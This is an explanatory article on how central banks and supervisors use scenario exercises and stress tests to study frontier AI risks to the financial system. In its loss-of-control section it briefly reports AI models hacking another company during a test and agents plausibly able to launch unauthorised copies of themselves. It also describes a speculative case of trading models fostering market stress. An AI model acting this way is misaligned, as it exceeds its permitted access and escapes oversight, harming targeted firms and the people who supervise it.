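# Scenario analysis of frontier AI risks by public authorities

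## What these exercises are and why authorities run them

In scenario analysis of frontier AI risks, public authorities work through hypothetical events to study harms from the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In a typical case, a central bank asks the banks it supervises to suppose that attackers have obtained a new AI model and are using it to exploit software flaws faster than firms can fix them. One of the flaws is in a program that most of the banks use. Each bank then has to say which systems it would switch off, whether it would install a fix before testing it, how it would pay out wages in the meantime, and how many days it could continue like that. The central bank compares the answers because a step that is sensible for one bank, such as cutting its link to a payment system, may do serious damage if ten banks take it on the same morning.

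The Bank of England has described similar events. Its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* sets out three "indicative" scenarios, the worst of which assumes that frontier AI keeps improving rapidly, malicious actors soon gain access to it, and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of known but unrepaired flaws then rises sharply. Suppliers may be unable to help all their clients at once, some firms have to install fixes that haven't been properly tested, and the disruption could spread to payments, trading and the settlement of trades.

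Many of these exercises are exploratory. Authorities run them to learn about a risk, and the results do not automatically set capital or other requirements. Authorities use constructed scenarios because they so far have little record of losses from frontier AI with which to estimate future ones.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In mid-2026, the Bank of England's examples were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

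A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, while a forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. A family that discusses what it would do if the boiler broke down on the coldest night of the year is using a scenario. The family need not believe that the boiler will fail, and its plan was not a mistake if the boiler lasts the winter. Authorities are careful about this distinction. When the Bank of England launched a test of the seven largest British banks and building societies in 2025, it stated that the scenario "is not a forecast of macroeconomic and financial conditions" (FF News, *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*).

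A stress test examines whether an institution or a whole system would hold up in a severe scenario. A couple does the same when they work out whether they could still pay the mortgage if one of them lost their job. The Bank of England's web page *Stress testing* lists several types. Some measure the financial strength of banks, insurers and central counterparties (firms that stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it). System-wide exploratory scenarios study a particular market or the entire financial system, and another type covers operational disruption such as a cyberattack.

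A capital buffer is loss-absorbing funding that a bank holds above its minimum requirement so that it can keep lending when it takes losses. Buffers help only if banks are willing to use them. In July 2026 the Bank of England proposed changes that would let banks run some of them down more easily in a crisis, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England warns AI is making the financial system more vulnerable*. In the software case, a buffer would cover some of the losses but would not, on its own, bring a payment system back into service.

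In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers work through a hypothetical crisis together as it unfolds. For example, school staff might discuss how to respond to a flood while the head teacher announces a new problem every ten minutes.

### The public bodies and their questions

Six kinds of public body have reasons to run or join such exercises. The same event raises a different question for each of them.

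| Kind of body | British example | Question it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Bank of England | Would the shock spread through the financial system and interrupt payments, credit or insurance? |
| Financial supervisor | Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank); Financial Conduct Authority | Could this firm stay solvent and go on serving its customers? |
| Finance ministry | HM Treasury | What would the damage cost the economy and the public purse, and do the authorities need new powers? |
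| Cyber agency | National Cyber Security Centre | What can attackers do now, and which defences work against them? |
| Civil-emergency office | Cabinet Office | Who acts first if power, telecoms and payments fail together? |
| Government foresight unit | Government Office for Science | Which possible futures should today's policies be able to cope with? |

For its July 2026 report, the Bank of England took evidence on what the models can do from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, and an assessment of attackers from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Bank used both to work out the implications for finance. That month it also launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum for regulators, the Treasury, the NCSC and financial institutions with access to advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

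Much of the interest in system-wide exercises comes from the difference between asking whether each firm is sound, as a supervisor does, and asking whether the whole financial system is, as a central bank does. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is responsible for identifying and reducing risks to the system as a whole. Its April 2025 paper on AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, argues that the system can be in danger even when every firm manages its own risks well, because firms often lack the information or incentive to consider how their decisions affect others. A supervisor who inspects firms one at a time could therefore find nothing wrong while the system is at risk.

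### The main classes of risk

*Misuse* is a person's use of a capable model to do deliberate harm. Financial authorities have studied cyberattacks more than any other form of it. The Bank of England reported in July that in one AISI test of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to do a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. Defenders have the same tools, which leaves them with more flaws to fix. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate. An attacker needs only one flaw that a bank has overlooked, so for every reported flaw the bank must confirm that it is real, find out which of its systems contain it, and obtain, test and install a fix without breaking anything. More flaws mean more hurried changes, which cause outages even when no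 attacker is involved.

Misuse also includes weapons development, such as using a model to help design or produce a biological or chemical weapon. That danger is mainly the responsibility of security and public health bodies, although a serious attack would affect the financial system through the wider economy.

*Loss of control over AI agents.* An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Its operators lose control when it does things they neither asked for nor wanted, which can happen without any malicious person being involved. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The FPC afterwards treated this and similar incidents as grounds for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. Sarah Breeden, then the Bank's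 deputy governor for financial stability, said the safeguard of having a human approve all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The research organisation METR concluded in May 2026 that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means to start unauthorised copies of themselves, but could not do so robustly.

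*Failure of shared AI providers.* Few banks build large models themselves. Most rent them from a small number of companies, usually over the internet. The FPC reasoned in its April 2025 paper that if customer-facing services come to depend on those models, an outage of one or several of them could leave many firms unable to make time-critical payments. As a precedent from outside AI, the committee cited the worldwide outage of July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted some banking and payment services. The severity of such a failure depends largely on whether firms can switch quickly to another provider.

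*Correlated behaviour in markets.* Suppose many funds trade with similar models trained on similar data. When the price of a bond drops, the models all sell. The sales push the price down further, and funds that bought with borrowed money must then sell as well to repay their lenders, even though no single fund has acted unreasonably. The same Bank of England paper extends the argument to lending, where a hidden error in a widely used model could lead many banks to underestimate the same risk, much as lenders collectively mispriced risk before the 2008 financial crisis. It also describes a more speculative case, in which trading models learn that market stress is profitable and begin to act in ways that make it more likely.

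There is less evidence for this class than for cyberattack. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms said that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some autonomous decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. In July 2026 the Bank still found trading firms using agents mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk tasks. AI might even make markets steadier if it helps investment managers offer clients more varied portfolios or helps funds manage their borrowing.

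*A collapse of AI investment.* Investors have paid high prices for shares in AI companies, and the companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. The Bank of England estimated that the largest builders were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). If investors lose confidence, share prices fall, and they fall further where many investors hold the same shares or have borrowed to buy them. Lenders then begin to doubt that the debt will be repaid. Because much of the financing is opaque, a bank may discover late how much of the loss it must bear.

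### Two meanings of "AI risk"

The collapse of AI investment differs in kind from the other four classes. A faulty car can injure its driver, and a car maker's shares can fall because too few people buy its cars. Both could be called "car risk", but nobody would study them with the same test. Authorities use "AI risk" for both kinds of problem, often in one document. In the foreword to its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank placed cyber threats and dependence on a few providers next to the ambitious earnings expectations behind AI share prices.

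The two risks can move in opposite directions. The danger from attackers grows as models become more capable, while investors lose money if AI earns less than they expected when they invested. "Everybody's priced to be a winner," the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said of the investment risk, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). An exercise on attackers needs a map of each firm's software and suppliers, and one on investment needs a list of what each firm owns and whom it has lent to.

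The distinction is not always clear. Early in 2026, new AI models led investors to doubt the future of some software companies, so the market fall came from AI's success rather than from disappointment with it. The two kinds of trouble may also occur together. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC warned that AI financing was linking markets more closely, and that reliance on common technologies and providers was doing the same to firms' operations.

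### Why interest grew between 2025 and 2026

The FPC's April 2025 paper named four areas of concern:

- greater use of AI in the core financial decisions of banks and insurers, such as whom to lend to and at what price;
- greater use of AI in financial markets;
- operational risks from the companies that provide AI services;
- a changing threat of cyberattack from outside.

The paper is cautious. The committee wrote mostly about what AI "could" do, stressed how uncertain its development was, and planned chiefly to monitor it through surveys, supervisors' reports and conversations with firms. It mentioned scenario exercises only as a possible future source of information. The four areas did not include a fall in the value of AI companies, and the committee treated autonomous agents as something that might worsen the other risks.

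Events of the following year made the fourth area the most prominent. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and by early 2026 it had revised the doubling time to around four months. In April 2026 Bailey said he saw major cybersecurity risks from Anthropic's Mythos model (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). Ordinary attacks were also becoming more frequent. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, cited over 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain in 2025, up from 89 the year before.

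On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement to regulated firms and operators of financial market infrastructure. They largely dropped the conditional wording of 2025. They wrote that current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber operations, and did so faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They told firms to act in five areas: the board's understanding of the risk, how quickly firms find and repair flaws, risks from suppliers, protection against intrusion, and recovery after an attack.

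The Bank itself qualified the claim about skilled practitioners two months later. AISI ran its tests without active defenders, so the results do not show that a model can reliably break into a well-defended bank. But the Bank said progress had been too fast for anyone to count on that limit lasting. Firms seem to share the concern. Business Quarter reported that 88 per cent of the financial firms that responded to research by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

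The joint statement created no new obligations, and the authorities explained in a closing note that it brought together existing messages and was not meant to introduce new expectations. They also could not learn from it how hundreds of firms, each following the advice in its own way, would affect one another in a real emergency. In November 2026 the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational stress test will include a frontier AI scenario.

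## How an exploratory exercise differs from a test that sets capital

A bank that does badly in a stress test that sets capital may have to raise more money from its shareholders. Doing badly in an exploratory exercise may lead to nothing worse than private feedback from its supervisor. The Bank of England uses both. In the stress testing approach it published in 2024, it planned a full test of the largest banks' capital every other year, lighter checks in the years between, and exploratory exercises on risks that do not follow the economic cycle. It named AI adoption, climate change and demographic change as possible subjects for exploratory exercises.

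### A capital-setting test, step by step

The 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test was the first under the new approach. Seven firms took part: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. Together they provide about 75 per cent of bank lending to British households and businesses.

Bank of England staff begin a stress test by writing a scenario that is severe enough to reveal weaknesses but could credibly happen. The scenario in *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) lasts five years. Political tensions quadruple the price of gas and cut world trade by a fifth. Inflation rises and Bank Rate, the Bank's own interest rate, goes up to 8 per cent. British output falls by 5 per cent, house prices fall by 28 per cent and unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent. Staff based the size of the shocks on past recessions and adjusted it for present conditions. They make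 the scenario harsher when lending and asset prices are growing fast, and milder after a crash, so that banks build up capital in good years and can use it in bad ones.

Each bank then estimates what the scenario would do to its loans, investments and income. It must assume that it keeps serving creditworthy customers, so it can't avoid losses by refusing to lend. It may count emergency measures such as cancelling dividends and bonuses if the Bank finds them realistic. The Bank also runs its own models, compares the seven submissions and adjusts them where its judgement differs. In 2025 the final estimate of loan losses was £112 billion over the five years.

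From these estimates the Bank calculates how far each bank's capital ratio would fall. The main measure is the Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio:

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

CET1 capital is mostly money from shareholders and profits that the bank has kept. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, each weighted by its risk, so £100 lent against a house counts for less than £100 lent to a struggling company. The ratio of capital to these assets can therefore fall because losses reduce the capital or because a recession makes the remaining loans riskier.

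In the 2025 test the banks' combined ratio fell from 14.5 per cent to a low of 11.0 per cent in the first year. The Bank of England published the components. Income after costs added 3.3 percentage points. Losses took away 5.6 points, mostly through bad loans (3.3) and trading (2.0). Riskier assets, taxes, dividends and other items removed a further 1.9, and emergency measures gave back 0.8. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

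The Bank next compares the low point with a "hurdle rate", the level of capital it expects a bank to keep throughout the scenario. For 2025 it used the banks' minimum requirements, 6.2 per cent on average, while it studied the effect of a change in accounting rules. It expects to return to a stricter threshold in future, with an extra buffer for banks whose failure would do the most damage. That threshold would have averaged 7.8 per cent, and all seven banks stayed above it too. Barclays came closest to its minimum, with a low point of 9.3 per cent against 7.2, and Nationwide had the most room, with 14.5 against 6.5. Together the banks finished about £60 billion above the stricter threshold, but they had held about £45 billion of that as spare capital before the test began, so a comfortable result can reflect a bank's starting position more than the safety of its loans.

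Finally, the authorities decide what the results mean for capital buffers. The FPC sets a countercyclical buffer on banks' British business and can release it in a downturn. It kept this buffer at 2 per cent in December 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can set a further buffer for an individual bank. No bank had to strengthen its capital after the 2025 test, and as of 2024 the Bank had not asked any participant for a plan to do so since 2016. The FPC also considered the results when it lowered its benchmark for system-wide capital requirements from about 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The benchmark uses a slightly broader measure of capital than CET1.

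Even this last step requires judgement. The Bank told participants that "there is not a mechanical link" between the test and its view of how much capital a particular bank needs. Supervisors also look at the bank's own stress tests and how well it manages its risks.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Harbour Bank lends only in Britain. It starts with £14 billion of CET1 capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14 per cent. Its hurdle rate is 8 per cent. The two columns differ only in the estimate of bad loans.

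| Harbour Bank (invented) | Lighter loan losses | Heavier loan losses |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital at the start | £14.0bn | £14.0bn |
| Income after costs | +£2.0bn | +£2.0bn |
| Bad loans | −£5.0bn | −£7.0bn |
| Trading and other losses | −£2.0bn | −£2.0bn |
| Cancelled bonuses and other emergency savings | +£1.0bn | +£1.0bn |
| CET1 capital at the low point | £10.0bn | £8.0bn |
| Risk-weighted assets at the low point | £110bn | £110bn |
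| Lowest CET1 ratio | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Capital needed to meet the 8% hurdle rate | £8.8bn | £8.8bn |
| Result | £1.2bn above | £0.8bn below |

With the heavier losses, Harbour Bank falls below the hurdle rate and may have to act, for example by issuing shares or paying smaller dividends.

Supervisors also look at how far the capital ratio falls. Every British bank holds a buffer of 2.5 per cent and a countercyclical buffer of 2 per cent, which together cover a fall of 4.5 percentage points. The ratio falls by 4.9 points with the lighter losses, 0.4 more than these buffers cover, and by 6.7 points with the heavier losses, 2.2 more than they cover. The PRA could use the excess as a starting point for the bank's individual buffer and then adjust it. On £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, changing one estimate raises that starting point from about £0.4 billion to about £2.2 billion, so the method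 needs loss estimates that people have reason to trust.

### What an exploratory exercise changes

An exploratory exercise usually has no hurdle rate, so no bank passes or fails. The Bank of England expects to publish most results only for the participants as a group, with the amount of detail depending on how new the risk is and how uncertain the estimates are. It uses the findings in supervision and wider policy, and expects banks to use them to manage their own risks.

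Designers of an exploratory exercise also have more freedom. They can use several scenarios, or one that lasts for decades. They can run a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome and looks for events that could produce it. They can hold several rounds, revealing new information between them, and invite insurers, pension funds or hedge funds if the risk involves those firms.

The biggest difference is what the authority wants to find out. The main result of an exploratory exercise is often what firms say they would do, whereas a capital test treats a bank's emergency measures as an adjustment to its capital ratio, worth 0.8 percentage points in 2025.

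| | 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test | Climate exercise, 2021–22 | First SWES, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Seven banks and building societies | The same seven, plus large insurers | About 50 firms of many kinds |
| Scenario | One five-year recession | Three paths of 30 years each | A market shock lasting ten days |
| Hurdle rate | Yes | No | No |
| Main output | Each bank's lowest capital ratio | Estimated losses and planned responses | The effect of firms' combined actions on markets |
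| Results for named firms | Yes | No | No |

### Climate exercises in Britain and Canada

The Bank of England launched its climate exercise in June 2021 and published the findings in May 2022 as *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)*. Participants worked through three scenarios. In "Early Action", governments steadily raise the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide from about $30 to just under $900 by 2050. In "Late Action", they wait until 2030, after which the cost climbs past $1,000 and the sudden change causes a recession. In "No Additional Action", they take no further action, and by the end of the scenario the world is 3.3°C warmer than before industrialisation. The Bank deliberately made this last scenario severe by bringing forward damage that would otherwise occur later in the century.

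Banks estimated that Late Action would cause them about £110 billion in extra loan losses over the 30 years, around 30 per cent more than Early Action. Across firms and scenarios, losses averaged 10 to 15 per cent of annual profits. These figures were very uncertain. When several firms assessed the same corporate customers, the most cautious estimates of losses were on average around ten times the least cautious. The Bank's staff thought the rise in British insurance losses could be up to four times what insurers had submitted.

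A spread that wide would make a capital test's result almost meaningless. If Harbour Bank's bad loans could as easily be £1 billion as £10 billion, the same calculation would justify either no individual buffer or one of about £5 billion.

The Bank did not ask firms to project trading losses or calculate in detail how their risk-weighted assets would change. It also told them to assume that their loans and investments stayed as they were at the end of 2020. This assumption made the results easier to compare but probably overstated the losses, because a bank can change whom it lends to over 30 years.

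The firms' planned responses were more revealing. Banks and insurers meant to withdraw from much the same carbon-intensive industries. That may be prudent for one bank, but if they all do it, energy companies could lose their funding before there is enough renewable power to replace what they supply. In the hottest scenario, insurers' responses implied that about 7 per cent of the households they covered could end up without insurance. Some of those households would then struggle to remortgage, so the insurers' decisions would also create problems for banks.

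"This exercise will not be used to set capital requirements related to climate risk," the Bank of England wrote when it published the results. A year earlier, it had promised in its *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) that projected losses "will not be tied directly to actions participants are required to take". But the Bank also said that such work could in time help the FPC judge whether the whole system had enough capital for climate risks, and it planned a research conference on the subject for late 2022. The more immediate consequences were in supervision. The Bank undertook to give each firm its own feedback, and the PRA was to use the evidence when checking firms against its 2019 expectations for managing climate risk.

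Canada's Standardized Climate Scenario Exercise of 2024 involved far more institutions, many of them small. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, ran it with Quebec's regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF). *Strengthening Climate Risk Financial Resilience*, by Alaghmandan, Arora and colleagues, reports that the two regulators received over 150 submissions on behalf of more than 250 institutions.

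The exercise was partly a training programme. The regulators supplied common methods, and the institutions had to work out where their properties were and which industries they lent to. Before the exercise, only 28 per cent of deposit-taking institutions had any experience turning addresses into map coordinates. By the end, participants had done this for 12.8 million properties. The regulators could then count how many stood in places where a once-in-a-century flood would be more than half a metre deep.

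The exercise also covered wildfire and the shift away from fossil fuels. If that shift came late, expected losses over the life of the loans rose by 73 per cent. Fossil fuel companies accounted for 83 per cent of the increase, although they made up 7 per cent of the lending examined. Institutions seemed able to absorb the modelled losses in the short to medium term, but the method left out knock-on effects such as broken supply chains.

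The Canadian regulators tied the exercise to capital more closely than the Bank of England had. Alaghmandan and colleagues wrote, "We will incorporate physical risks into our regular reviews of institutions' capital models," and they expected institutions to "maintain adequate capital buffers for physical risk exposures". A bank could therefore have to hold more capital because of what its supervisor learned from the exercise, but the increase would come from a later review of the bank's own models rather than from a calculation based on its submission.

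### System-wide exercises

The Bank's first system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) gave firms ten days to respond, whereas the climate exercises gave them decades. The Bank of England (2024) called it the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024). The Bank launched the exercise in June 2023, sent out the scenario that November and reported a year later.

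In the Bank of England's scenario, interest rates jumped suddenly, risky assets fell in price and a hedge fund defaulted. *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario* (2023) described the shocks as "severe, but plausible". The Bank concentrated on a few markets that matter most to Britain, including those for gilts (British government bonds) and gilt repo. A repo is a short loan secured on a bond. The borrower sells the bond and agrees to buy it back, often within days.

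The Bank of England planned two rounds to account for how firms' actions affect one another. Suppose in the first round 20 funds say they would get through the shock by borrowing from the same five banks, while the banks say they would lend less. Each answer is sensible, but they can't all come true. In a second round the organisers can tell the funds that the loans are not available and ask what they would do instead. A fund might then have to sell bonds, which would lower their price for everyone else.

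In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, banks became more cautious, and some non-bank firms did not get all the repo loans they had expected (Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress*). Pension schemes had less flexibility than in the 2022 gilt crisis, when some raised cash by selling foreign assets. That option was less useful in the scenario because the shock hit markets worldwide (Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like*). The Bank concluded that action taken after recent shocks had made the gilt market more resilient, although more work was necessary (A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise* (2024)).

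Insurance Times described the exercise as "not a test of resilience of the individual firms participating", and the Bank did not intend to publish information about individual firms. Many participants, such as pension schemes, are not subject to bank capital requirements. A capital buffer would also have been a poor remedy for the problem the Bank found, because a fund that can't borrow for a week needs cash.

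Around the time of the final report, the Bank was developing a way to lend directly to pension funds and some other non-banks in a crisis. In September 2025 it published possible reforms to the gilt repo market, including a minimum amount of collateral for some loans. City AM's *Bond traders* reported traders' objections that rules for the whole market could be disproportionate and have harmful side effects. It is hard to say how far the SWES prompted these proposals, because the Bank was already worried about hedge funds' borrowing in that market.

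The Bank of England's second SWES, now under way, covers private markets, including private equity, in which funds buy whole companies, and private credit, in which funds lend to companies directly. The Bank said in December 2025 that it chose these markets because they had grown greatly over two decades and had never been through a broad economic downturn at their present size. It is concerned about financial stability and about whether British companies could still get finance.

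A test of banks alone would cover only part of this. A pension scheme may put money into a fund that also borrows from a bank and lends to a software company. If the software company fails, the bank knows about its own loan to the fund but may know little about the pension scheme or the fund's other lenders. The 2025 capital test included an analysis of banks' lending to private market funds, and the SWES extends the inquiry to the other participants. Its scenario also includes an AI-related shock.

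### Hard cases for the definition

An exercise is not exploratory just because its results do not mechanically set capital requirements, since the Bank of England also denied any mechanical link for its 2025 capital test. The Bank blurred the boundary further in its 2024 approach, where it wrote that any stress test "can be used as an input to setting capital buffers".

It is more useful to compare what the authority commits itself to before anyone submits an answer. A bank in the capital test knows that supervisors will consider its result in a regular decision about its buffers, and that it may have to act if its ratio falls below the hurdle rate. Banks in the climate exercise knew that their results would have neither consequence.

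How an authority publishes its results is a less reliable sign of whether an exercise is exploratory. In 2024 the Bank tested the banking system against two scenarios, relying mainly on its own models. It does not generally publish bank-by-bank results from such desk exercises, so this one could look exploratory to outsiders. But the Bank used it to help set the countercyclical capital buffer.

An exploratory exercise does not directly set a bank's capital, but it can lead to demands from supervisors. After the climate exercise, for example, a supervisor might tell a bank to improve its poor data on customers' emissions. That costs money, and few banks would feel free to refuse. The exercise still counts as exploratory because the demand is based on expectations the PRA had already published, not on the size of the loss the bank reported. An exploratory exercise could also affect capital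 indirectly. The PRA can enlarge a bank's individual buffer if it considers the bank's risk management significantly weak, and in principle the exercise could supply some of the evidence.

A qualitative test can lead to required repairs. Suppose a supervisor simulates a cyberattack and finds that a bank would need five days to restore its payments. The bank's impact tolerance, the longest disruption that it or the authority will accept, is two days, so the supervisor orders it to build a second data centre by the following June. No capital ratio has changed, but the building work may cost the bank more than a small capital buffer would.

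Whether this exercise was exploratory depends on where the obligation to make repairs came from. If the organisers announced that any bank exceeding two days must make repairs, they had set a pass mark, and the exercise was not exploratory. If the bank already had a legal duty to recover within two days, the exercise could still be exploratory, because the supervisor was using its results to enforce an existing rule. The bank's managers would probably notice little difference between the two cases.

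The Bank of England says it made the financial market shock in its 2025 capital test consistent with what it had learned from the first SWES. An exploratory exercise can therefore affect later capital requirements, even though no firm's submission to the SWES was used to set its own buffer.

### What carries over from climate to AI

Much of the benefit of the climate exercises came from the work firms had to do before they could answer. Canadian lenders, for example, had to find out where their properties were. In an exercise on frontier AI, a bank would need to know which of its systems contain a particular program and which services would stop if an AI provider failed. That inventory, like the lenders' list of addresses, would be useful whatever the scenario.

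Disagreement between firms would also be informative. Suppose seven banks estimate how long they could manage without the same AI provider, and their answers range from four hours to four weeks. The authority would learn that the banks had no common way of making the estimate, though not which answer was right. It could also check whether their plans conflict, for instance because they all intend to switch to the same alternative provider. British firms relied heavily on outside companies for climate data and projections, and the Bank of England told them to scrutinise that material more closely. A bank that depends on an AI company's own account of its model is in much the same position.

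The difference in speed is harder to manage. The climate exercise used balance sheets from the end of 2020 and reported 17 months later, a delay that hardly matters over 30 years. At the pace METR estimated in early 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete would double more than four times in 17 months. An exercise on the same timetable would therefore report on models that were long out of date.

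The climate scenarios also had a firmer scientific basis. The Bank adapted them from scenarios developed by climate scientists and the Network for Greening the Financial System, an international group of central banks and supervisors. Climate scientists can calculate roughly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but nobody can make a similar calculation of what a given amount of computing power will enable an attacker to do two years from now.

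Attackers also respond to what they learn. Publishing a list of banks that are slow to repair their software would help people who want to attack them, whereas publishing a flood map does not make floods worse. The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason for publishing only combined results than any that applied to the climate exercise.

The harm may also take a different form. For banks, the climate exercise focused on losses from bad loans that build up over years, which large enough profits and capital can absorb. A cyberattack could stop payments within hours. A collapse in AI investment would be closer to an ordinary capital test, because banks would lose money on loans and shares.

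The first SWES is a closer model than the climate exercise for fast events in which firms' reactions affect one another. But its designers could draw on recent crises, including the market turmoil at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the gilt crisis of 2022, according to Central Banking's *Bank of England launches system-wide stress-test scenario*. They knew how far prices had moved in those crises, and many participants had traded through them.

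## Why past losses say little about frontier AI

Designers of a frontier AI exercise have no comparable crises to draw on. They also can't use the method insurers apply to ordinary risks, because it depends on a long record of past losses.

### How insurers estimate losses

Insurers usually ask how often a harmful event happens (its frequency) and how much each event costs (its severity). Suppose a company insures 10,000 cars and expects 500 accidents a year, paying out an average of £3,000 per accident. It expects to pay 500 × £3,000, or £1.5 million, a year, so it must charge at least £150 per car.

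Both numbers vary from year to year. Banks face the same problem when they estimate operational losses, which come from failures of systems, staff or procedures. *Impact of Insurance for Operational Risk* (2010) sets out the standard model:

annual loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of events in the year, and each X is the cost of one event. A computer can use past records to draw a random number of events and a random cost for each, then add up the costs. Repeating this 100,000 times gives the insurer 100,000 simulated years to rank by total cost.

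The most expensive imaginary years determine how much capital the insurer needs. Under the PRA Rulebook, insurers in the main solvency regime must hold enough to absorb their losses over one year at a confidence level of 99.5 per cent, which corresponds to roughly the 500th most expensive imaginary year. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) describes this as surviving all but the extreme events that occur less than once every 200 years.

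A one-in-200-year loss has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in any year, including the year after it last happened. The chance of at least one such loss is about 5 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over 200.

The rule covers "all quantifiable risks", so it applies only to risks that someone can quantify. Insurers have decades of claims data on car accidents and house fires, and bank supervisors have data from past recessions.

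### The arithmetic of a short record

The public has used frontier AI widely for about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if nothing in that time met an authority's definition of an AI catastrophe, four years are too few to show that the annual probability of one is small.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year. If p stays the same and the years are independent of each other, the chance of four quiet years in a row is (1 − p)⁴. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest p that the record allows is the one that would produce four quiet years only 5 per cent of the time:

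(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four quiet years are therefore compatible with an annual probability as high as 53 per cent. This figure is an upper limit, and the actual risk may be lower. Four years is too short a record to show much about the risk, just as four years without a flood would tell a family living beside a river little about the chance of one.

The same formula gives the number of quiet years, n, that would support a claim of at most 1 in 200:

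n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598

Such a record would have had to begin in about 1428.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability the record allows (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

A short record cannot settle a disagreement between experts. If one expert puts the annual probability of a major loss at 1 in 200 and another puts it at 1 in 20, the first would have given four years without one a 98 per cent chance and the second an 81 per cent chance, so neither should be surprised that none has occurred.

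If banks all depend on one AI provider, four years without a failure there provide only four years of evidence, however many banks are counted. An authority that counted 100 such banks separately would have 400 bank-years without a catastrophic AI failure, and its upper limit on the chance of one would fall to about 0.75 per cent a year for each bank. That lower limit would not be justified, because it assumes that the banks' failures are independent.

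The assumption of constant risk matters just as much. If the annual probability of a loss doubles each year, from 1 per cent to 2, 4 and then 8, the chance of four years without a loss is still about 86 per cent. An analyst who averaged those four probabilities would put the annual risk at just under 4 per cent, but the risk in the fifth year would be 16 per cent.

### Why the risk does not stay constant

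If the length of software tasks that AI models can handle doubles about every four months, as METR estimates, it grows eightfold in a year. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee in July 2026, Bailey (2026) warned firms not to assume "that the change in risk profile is static from here on". He also wrote that attackers were held back because the strongest models were costly to use at scale and struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions, and because their makers restricted access to them. Low past losses may partly reflect these limits, which could soon disappear.

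Under the rules for insurers, an insurer must recalculate its capital requirement without delay if its risks depart significantly from the assumptions behind that requirement. An insurer with a large exposure to frontier AI might have to do so several times a year.

Past losses are a less reliable guide to cyberattacks than to house fires, because attackers study defences and look for ways around them. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* reports that the head of Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada attributed a significant number of incidents to AI. Two fortnights of data from one broker don't establish a trend, but they show how quickly an estimate based on past incidents could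 go out of date.

The loss rate could also fall. Bailey wrote that organisations seemed so far to have used the strongest models mainly to find and repair flaws. He cited Anthropic's claim that it had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May.

### One hundred firms with the same average loss

Insurers prefer losses to be independent, meaning that a claim from one customer doesn't make a claim from another more likely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence as one of six conditions for an insurable risk.

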